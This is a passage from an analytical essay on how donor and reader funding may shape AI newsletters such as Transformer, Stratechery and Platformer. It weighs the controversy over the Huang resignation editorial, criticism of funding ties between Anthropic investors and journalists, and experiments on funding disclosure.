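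Suppose researchers dealt with all this and scored eight newsletters from 0 (calm) to 10 (alarmed). The donor-funded ones get 5, 6, 7 and 8, averaging 6.5, and the reader-funded ones get 1, 3, 8 and 10, averaging 5.5. The squared distances of the eight scores from their overall average of 6 add up to 60. The difference between the two groups accounts for only 2 of that, or about 3%, and the rest is variation among newsletters with the same kind of funding.

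But the result depends on which newsletters they choose. If they left out the one that scored 1, the reader-funded average would rise to 7, and subscriptions would seem to make writers more alarmed than grants do. It would be safest to include every AI newsletter above a certain size. Coding thousands of articles wouldn't solve the problem, because all of Transformer's articles share one editor and one main donor.

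Separating the effect of funding from that of writers' existing beliefs is harder still. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a Tarbell fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, looking at what both groups published before and after applying. If the share of articles about catastrophic risk rose from 10% to 22% among the fellows, but also rose from 10% to 18% among the near-misses, perhaps because AI had become more dangerous, researchers could attribute only 4 points of the fellows' 12-point rise to the fellowship.

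Even those 4 points would combine the effects of the money, the training and the editors at the host newsroom. Tarbell would also have to share its rankings of applicants, with the applicants' permission. It would be simpler to study freelancers, by checking whether the same person's articles differ in tone between donor-funded and reader-funded publications. Researchers would need to know who proposed each subject, because a writer may save her most worrying ideas for the editor most likely to buy them.

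In all these comparisons, the coders shouldn't know who wrote or paid for an article. They would record probabilities separately from emotional words, and a writer's own forecasts separately from those she quoted. Two people would code each article, and if they often disagreed, the researchers would need clearer rules before comparing anything.

In the October issue with the "cyberpocalypse" headline, Hashim and colleagues announced that Transformer was leaving the Tarbell Center to become an independent organisation, and asked foundations to help pay for it. If new donors replace much of Coefficient Giving's money while Hashim remains editor, researchers could compare his coverage before and after the change. They would have to choose the dates carefully, because a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would make almost any newsletter sound more worried.

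## How funding affects whether they are believed

Comparing Transformer's coverage before and after a change of donors could suggest whether money had affected it, but it would not show whether the articles were accurate or whether readers would believe them. Arguments about who pays for the specialist press tend to treat these three questions as one.

A publication is independent if the people who pay for it, or could otherwise hurt it, don't affect what it prints. It is accurate if what it prints is true, and it has perceived credibility if readers believe it. A newsletter with no donors or advertisers can still make many mistakes. A company's announcement of its own share sale is usually accurate, because the law punishes false ones, but it isn't independent. Readers can also disbelieve a publication even if everything it prints is true.

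Evidence that a story is accurate doesn't show why the journalist chose it. Readers could check the figures in Shakeel Hashim's investigation of American Resolve against tax filings, but the filings didn't show why he had picked that nonprofit. Nathan Leamer's reply about an ideological crusade concerned only Hashim's motive.

### The call for Jensen Huang to resign

On 9 November 2026, in *Jensen Huang should resign*, Hashim (2026) called for Nvidia's chief executive to step down, just after Huang had admitted to an affair. Hashim wrote that the woman was reportedly a former senior executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, and that the US government believed she was a Chinese spy. Nvidia's board promised an investigation, but said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to think the affair had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

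Most of Hashim's case did not depend on the spying allegation. He argued that an affair with a customer is a conflict of interest whoever the customer is, and that Nvidia's code of conduct tells employees with such a conflict to take no part in the relevant decisions. He acknowledged that outsiders didn't yet know whether Huang had stepped back from those decisions or told the board. His other main charge was that Huang had misled investors in October by telling Bloomberg that his dealings with the executive were all about Megaspeed and "completely normal".

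Hashim called the October statements "clearly false", but they were false only if the affair was with the Megaspeed executive, which he had presented as a widespread belief, not an established fact. His subtitle says Huang "appears to have misled" investors, while the article's description for search engines makes the stronger claim that he "lied" to them. Although Transformer promises to put its criticisms to their targets before publishing, Hashim quoted only the board's statement and Nvidia's earlier comments, and didn't say whether he had asked the company to respond to his argument.

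These are complaints about accuracy and fairness, and a reader could make them without knowing who paid for Transformer.

Huang resigned on 12 November. Parekh reported that Huang left the board at once and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026) that the board reappointed him on 23 November.

Nobody has shown that the editorial contributed to Huang's departure. The New York Times, the Financial Times and Bloomberg had been reporting on the matter for weeks, and Nvidia's share price had already fallen. Hashim himself thought the board might keep Huang, since it had no clear successor and a lot of money at stake.

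The suspicion about Transformer's motives came from ZeroHedge, a combative American website on finance and politics. Ifeng, summarising ZeroHedge's article, linked the editorial to Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, and to Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. This implied that a publication paid for by an Anthropic investor had tried to bring down the head of another AI company.

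It is hard to see what an Anthropic investor would have gained. Anthropic was nine days from pricing its shares, and anyone hoping they would sell well had good reason to want a quiet month. Nick Patience (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI business, described the offering in *No Leather Jacket Required* as landing "in the middle of it all" and noted that some data centre companies Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money. Azhar (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 85% and called Huang the linchpin of the company.

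The funder's beliefs explain the editorial better than its investments do. Huang opposed export controls on chips and had complained to Ben Thompson about the influence of "doomers", so people who fear AI had reasons besides money to be glad to see him go. But Hashim had argued for tighter export controls months before the scandal, and he wouldn't have needed a donor to suggest the editorial. The funder seems to have chosen a writer who already agreed with it, rather than influenced what he wrote. No message from a donor or account from a member of staff has come to light, and there is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving knew about the editorial in advance.

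Hashim didn't mention the funder in the article, and Transformer's rules didn't require him to. A stricter rule might have made him disclose the Anthropic investment, but Anthropic comes up only in a joke about its chief executive. A rule that covered this article would probably cover nearly everything Transformer publishes, in which case a standing note at the foot of every email would make more sense.

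Ben Thompson, whose income comes from subscribers, took a different view of the same events. His summaries on Stratechery's *Regulation* page show that he first hoped Huang would survive, though with less influence. He then decided that governance, more than national security, was the main danger to Huang, which was close to Hashim's argument. After the resignation, he wrote that Huang's fall ended Nvidia's long-term prospects and the AI bubble.

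Thompson was no more careful with the facts. One of his summaries states as fact that Huang had admitted to an affair "with a Chinese spy", which Hashim had presented as the government's belief. After Nvidia's earnings, Thompson also wrote that Huang probably wasn't coming back, and if Ifeng's date is right, the board soon proved him wrong. The full articles may be more cautious than these short summaries.

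A reader could also suspect Thompson of going easy on Huang because he had interviewed him five times, but there is no more evidence for this than for the theory about Transformer. Thompson had admired Nvidia's strategy for years, which would explain his sympathy. Not all newsletter writers without Transformer's donor shared that sympathy. Patience, for example, thought that Nvidia and the rest of the industry might be better off without Huang.

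### Donors who own part of Anthropic

The wider accusation is that donors who own Anthropic shares fund frightening journalism because it helps the company. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, made this argument at length on X (Bass, 2026). He alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, his and Cari Tuna's foundation, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He said the stock's value had grown from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Readers can't confirm these figures from his post.

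Bass described a loop in which a rise in Anthropic's value lets the foundation give more to organisations that warn about AI, such as the Tarbell Center, and to those that test AI models. In his account, the warnings increase demand for the tests and for regulation, which he believes Anthropic wants. He concluded that an outside tester funded this way was "on Anthropic's payroll".

The word "payroll" is wrong, because in the arrangement he describes Anthropic pays these organisations nothing. But if his figures are roughly right, part of the loop makes sense, because organisations that rely on the foundation would have an interest in Anthropic doing well. A 1% rise in a holding of $7.7 billion would be worth $77 million, more than three times the $23.1 million that Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell, according to Manifund's grants database, Trace.

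That interest is much weaker for any particular article. An editor at Transformer can't expect a favourable article to raise Anthropic's share price, let alone expect Transformer to receive the gain as a grant. The incentive matters more to the donor, who decides which organisations to fund and could favour those that don't criticise Anthropic. Transformer hasn't avoided such criticism; Hashim criticised Anthropic in January 2026.

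Critics have also offered two theories of the donors' motives that don't fit together very well. In its first article on Tarbell, the Washington Examiner described the donors as sceptics of AI who wanted to amplify their concerns. About ten months later, the same paper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) presented organisations that warn about AI as backed by an AI company's allies. Donors could be both afraid of AI and invested in it. But if fear drives them, the journalism they fund should be hard on every AI company, and if profit drives them, it should be noticeably softer on Anthropic. Transformer's record fits the first prediction better.

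Like Moskovitz, Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, is a donor with a stake in Anthropic. It bought shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network (2024) announced the purchase, praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety, and said it hoped that investors with a social mission would help protect the company's safety priorities.

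Omidyar Network gave the size of that stake as just under 50,000 shares, bought "alongside" the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* put the three foundations' total at just under 250,000 shares for $7.5 million, of which Omidyar Network paid $1.5 million. The figures agree if the 50,000 shares were Omidyar Network's alone, since it paid a fifth of the money.

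Ifeng, following ZeroHedge, valued the stake at more than $55 million when Anthropic's shares began trading. But at the offer price of $83, 50,000 shares would be worth only about $4 million. The larger figure could still be right if Anthropic had split each old share into a dozen or so new ones, as companies often do before listing, but Ifeng doesn't mention a split.

### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

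ZeroHedge mainly criticized the newsletter writer Jasmine Sun. The New York Times announced on 17 November that it had hired her to write a weekly AI newsletter for its Opinion section. The next day, as Anthropic set its share price, the Times published her essay about what she had learned from a year of talking to the company's employees. Ifeng reported ZeroHedge's complaint that the Times hadn't told readers about the $50,000 she had received that year from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic investor.

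Omidyar Network's own pages support the facts about the money. In January, Omidyar Network (2026) named Sun one of nine Reporters in Residence, a programme for freelance journalists. The programme's advertisement, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month for six months and $2,000 for travel, a total of $50,000. Neither the residency nor the shares were secret, but according to ZeroHedge, readers were not given a sentence connecting them to the essay.

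If ZeroHedge described the essay correctly, the Times should have included that sentence. The residency ran from mid-January to mid-July, so it must have overlapped with much of Sun's year of conversations. Her subject as a resident was the "communities, values, and subcultures" behind the AI industry, which closely matches an essay on what Anthropic's employees believe. The stipend may therefore have paid for some of the reporting. Omidyar Network had also taken a public position on the essay's main question, whether Anthropic could keep its safety mission as a listed company.

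Disclosing a funding tie takes little space. When ImpactAlpha reported on the purchase of the Anthropic shares, it used about two lines in the middle of a paragraph to tell readers that Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation had sponsored some of its projects and that Ford had invested in the publication.

The claim that Omidyar Network influenced the essay is much weaker. The residency's terms gave Omidyar Network no say over what residents wrote, and it repeated in its reply to ZeroHedge that they have full editorial autonomy. Residents had to check in with its staff about twice a month and publish roughly one piece a month. A writer could learn from these check-ins which stories pleased the funder. But Sun's residency had ended four months before the essay appeared, so Omidyar Network had no payments left to withhold.

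The rest of the programme doesn't look like an attempt to raise Anthropic's value either. Omidyar Network said the 2026 residents would examine subjects including the concentration of power in AI, children's use of chatbots and the hidden labour behind the technology. An investor who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to fund that work.

ZeroHedge also pointed out that Sun had received money from Tarbell. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that Tarbell had paid for an article on data centres in August, which disclosed the grant, and not for the Times essay. This reply doesn't address the more general worry that a freelancer who has had one grant may want another, though the same worry applies to every freelancer and any editor who might hire them again.

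Ifeng wrote that there was no direct evidence of investors interfering with Sun's essay, and that ZeroHedge's article contained no response from the Times. Ifeng's account doesn't include a reply from Sun.

The story became exaggerated as other people repeated it. *NYTimes* (Strom, 2026), a column for the conservative site Hot Air, referred to "Anthropic funding" behind the new writer. The money came from Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, not from Anthropic itself. Omidyar Network had bought its shares from FTX's estate, so Anthropic didn't receive that payment.

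Some of the errors made the critics' case look weaker than it was. Ifeng cited a Fox News figure of more than $4.7 million for Coefficient Giving's support of Tarbell, about a fifth of what Trace records. ZeroHedge, despite its reputation, was right about the stipend. Dismissing the whole story because of its source would have been the same mistake as dismissing Transformer's figures because of Coefficient Giving's funding.

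The Guardian had already faced a similar argument when the Daily Caller News Foundation questioned Omidyar's support for its journalism. The Guardian answered that its series on AI and work was completely independent of its funders and that it kept a strict firewall. This could well be true, but readers had no way to check it.

Omidyar Network has also given residencies to people who have written for other newsletters. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, began a residency in January 2025. Marty Swant, a resident in Sun's group, had written for Transformer.

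### Whether to refuse the money

Publications could respond to these disputes by turning away donors who have a stake in AI companies. Richard Tofel argued against such vetting in an October 2026 essay on OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms, partly because a newsroom that refuses some donors seems to endorse the rest.

Anthropic's listing strengthens his argument. Broad index funds buy shares in large listed companies, so most foundations with ordinary portfolios will soon own a little of Anthropic. A newsroom that refused money from every Anthropic shareholder would have almost no donors left. It would have to set a threshold, such as Anthropic shares making up 5% of a foundation's assets, and keep checking holdings that foundations disclose late or not at all.

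His argument is less convincing for a publication with one main donor. If a newsroom has 40 donors and one of them has a large stake in Anthropic, the editor can offend that donor and lose only a small part of the budget. Finding more donors would protect Transformer's independence more than vetting the one it has.

Tofel was writing about what newsrooms should generally do, and a reporter who covers only one company is a likely exception. If Anthropic's employees provided most of the funding for a newsletter about Anthropic, few readers would believe its good news about the company, even if the editor were independent and all of the news were true. When a general newsroom takes OpenAI's money, readers can at least compare its coverage of OpenAI with that of rival newsrooms.

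### What sources and critics make of Tarbell's reporters

Researchers are often the best judges of technical articles about their work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research praised Tarbell's journalists when he recommended a donation. In his review, which Trace reproduces, he said they often did better than their more experienced colleagues, had high integrity and cared more about accuracy than attention-grabbing headlines.

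This is useful evidence about accuracy. Hobbhahn knows what his own papers say, so he can spot mistakes an editor would miss, and he could compare Tarbell's reporters with others. But he gave no count of errors, and he knew which reporters were Tarbell's. His remark that their questions were critical is also some evidence of independence, though it comes only from Apollo.

Zvi Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic. He credited Tarbell with sponsoring at least one person who went on to do good work, and marked his confidence in his assessment as medium. A third reviewer, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $7,500 after talking to Crosson for about an hour and a half. He said a couple of people had told him they were fans of Tarbell's reporters, but he worried that Tarbell was growing too quickly and not very cheaply.

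All three reviewers follow AI safety closely and were writing for people deciding where to donate. Their opinions show that Tarbell has a fairly good reputation among such people, but they are little evidence of how it looks to outsiders, such as a Republican Senate aide who has never heard of Apollo Research.

The Washington Examiner published a hostile outside review of Tarbell. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows, including the donor-paid reporters at Platformer and Understanding AI, and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It published no figures and didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters. It also counted articles on deepfakes, cheating, self-harm and data centres' energy use, though many reporters with no connection to effective altruism write about these subjects. The Examiner acknowledged that some of the fellows' stories were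 positive about AI and noted that negative headlines attract more readers anyway.

However, the Examiner did not accuse the fellows of getting facts wrong. It said that their articles went through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts published. The Examiner and Hobbhahn could both be right, because the Examiner complained about why those subjects received so much attention, while Hobbhahn praised how well the reporters handled a subject once they had chosen it.

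The Examiner made a similar complaint about The Argument, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies, but the magazine later published an article arguing that people should be able to sue AI companies and a positive review of a book about AI destroying humanity. A political magazine launched in 2025 would probably have covered both subjects without the grant. The Examiner offered no evidence that the funder had asked for either article.

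### Experiments on naming the funder

Perceived credibility is easier to study than independence, because researchers can show people the same text with different statements about who paid for it. The most relevant experiments come mostly from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on.

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, published in 2012 by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, is one of the best-known experiments on funding disclosure. The researchers sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder.

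When a summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would give the trial a better rating for rigour were 37% lower than when it named no funder. The odds of a doctor being more willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high as for a government-funded trial. Doctors marked down the best-designed trials about as much as the worst ones, so the funder's name made even good research less credible to them.

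Sara Schroter and colleagues got a different result in 2019, in *Effect of different financial competing interest statements on readers' perceptions of clinical educational articles*. About 750 British doctors each read a review article on gout or indigestion, accompanied by one of four statements about the authors' financial ties. The statements made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in the article. Fewer than one in ten of the invited doctors completed the study, so those who did may not have been typical.

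Research on news suggests that openness often makes little difference to readers. *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet*, a 2014 study by Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord, tested how 1,320 people in Sweden responded to several ways journalists can be open about their work. It found almost no effect on the credibility of either the article or its publisher. The study was about journalistic openness in general, so it doesn't show what would happen if a story named a controversial donor.

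Disclosure might also affect the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had about 150 students play a game in which some estimated the value of a jar of coins with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $24 on average when the estimators knew of the conflict, and about $20 when they didn't. The estimators allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough, so their estimates were less accurate with disclosure than without it.

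A newsletter writer has more to lose than a student guessing about coins, because the same readers will see next week's issue. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone to prevent bias. A writer who has declared a tie at the top of an article may feel less need to guard against its influence in the rest of it.

Officials might react more like Kesselheim's doctors than like the general public, since they too use technical writing to make decisions and know that funders have interests. But the doctors knew what a drug company wanted, while an aide who reads that Coefficient Giving funds Transformer may not know what Coefficient Giving is. Tani, Semafor's media editor, introduced Tarbell to readers as a nonprofit "close to the AI safety movement", which would be far more informative to the aide than the donor's name. The effect would probably also depend on party, and an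 official who already agreed with the AI safety community might trust the article more after learning who had paid for it.

A simple experiment could test how funding affects whether readers believe these publications. Researchers could show readers one Transformer article, telling some that a foundation worried about AI had paid for it, others that subscribers had, and the rest nothing. They would then ask whether readers believed particular facts in the article and whether they trusted the publication. To avoid deceiving readers, the researchers would have to make only true statements about the funding, so they might need to commission an article paid for by both such a foundation and subscribers.

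Finding enough officials would be harder. Suppose 60% of readers trusted the article without a funding statement and 55% trusted it with one. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Penta's large survey of Washington reached 2,060 policymakers, only some of whom work on AI. With 400 people in each group, researchers could detect a fall from 60% to 50%, but they would probably miss a fall to 55%.

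### The same questions for reader-funded writers

Reader-funded writers have no main donor to investigate, but they may have sponsors, clients, investments and sources they depend on. The table compares some of these ties with Transformer's.

| Publication | Tie | What is at stake | Where readers can learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving, its main funder | Most of the newsroom's income | Its standards page, and stories about the funder |
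| Understanding AI | Advertisers, since summer 2026 | Part of the income that supports two people | Its advertising policy and the advertisements |
| Interconnects | Nathan Lambert's advisory roles at Arcee AI and Mercor | Part of Lambert's living | His mid-2026 post about the newsletter |
| Platformer | Casey Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic | A partner's job | The top of Newton's columns about AI |
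| Stratechery | Interviews with executives such as Huang | Access that subscribers value | The published transcripts |

Nobody has shown that any of these ties changed an article. To be consistent, a critic would have to either clear Thompson, Lambert and Hashim for lack of proof or keep wondering about all three.

Newton's disclosure is in the best place, because anyone who reads the column will come across it. Someone who follows a link to one of Lambert's articles on AI models may never see the post about his advisory roles, and someone who reads a single Transformer story may never open its standards page.

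Sponsorship is the easiest of these ties to manage. Understanding AI bans sponsors that it is likely to write about, which removes the most obvious conflicts. A start-up that nobody expected to make news could still buy an advertisement and then have a scandal, but readers would at least have seen the advertisement and could take it into account.

A research firm with a newsletter, such as SemiAnalysis, has a strong reason to be accurate, since clients who lose money on a bad estimate won't come back. But some clients may be companies or investors with a stake in the subject. Newsletter readers generally can't see the client list, while Transformer's readers can look up its main donor.

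Share ownership has become a more pressing problem since Anthropic's listing, because any writer with a brokerage account can now buy shares in the company. A writer who works alone has no editor to enforce a ban like Transformer's. Even a modest holding could affect a writer's finances more than any one subscriber does. A 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would add $5,000 to a $50,000 holding, about as much as Interconnects keeps in a year from 39 subscribers.

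Writers' need to keep access to their sources is the hardest tie to disclose, because it concerns future interviews. Readers of Thompson's transcripts can't see the questions he decided not to ask. When Transformer relies on anonymous sources, its readers may not even know whose goodwill its reporters need.

Corrections are one of the few signs of accuracy that readers can track under either kind of funding. Transformer promises to mark every correction except very minor ones, and to repeat serious ones in the next newsletter. But counting corrections would be misleading, because an editor who fixes every error will have a longer list than one who ignores them. A fairer test would be to check 50 randomly chosen factual claims from each publication against documents or with people who were there, and count how many are correct.
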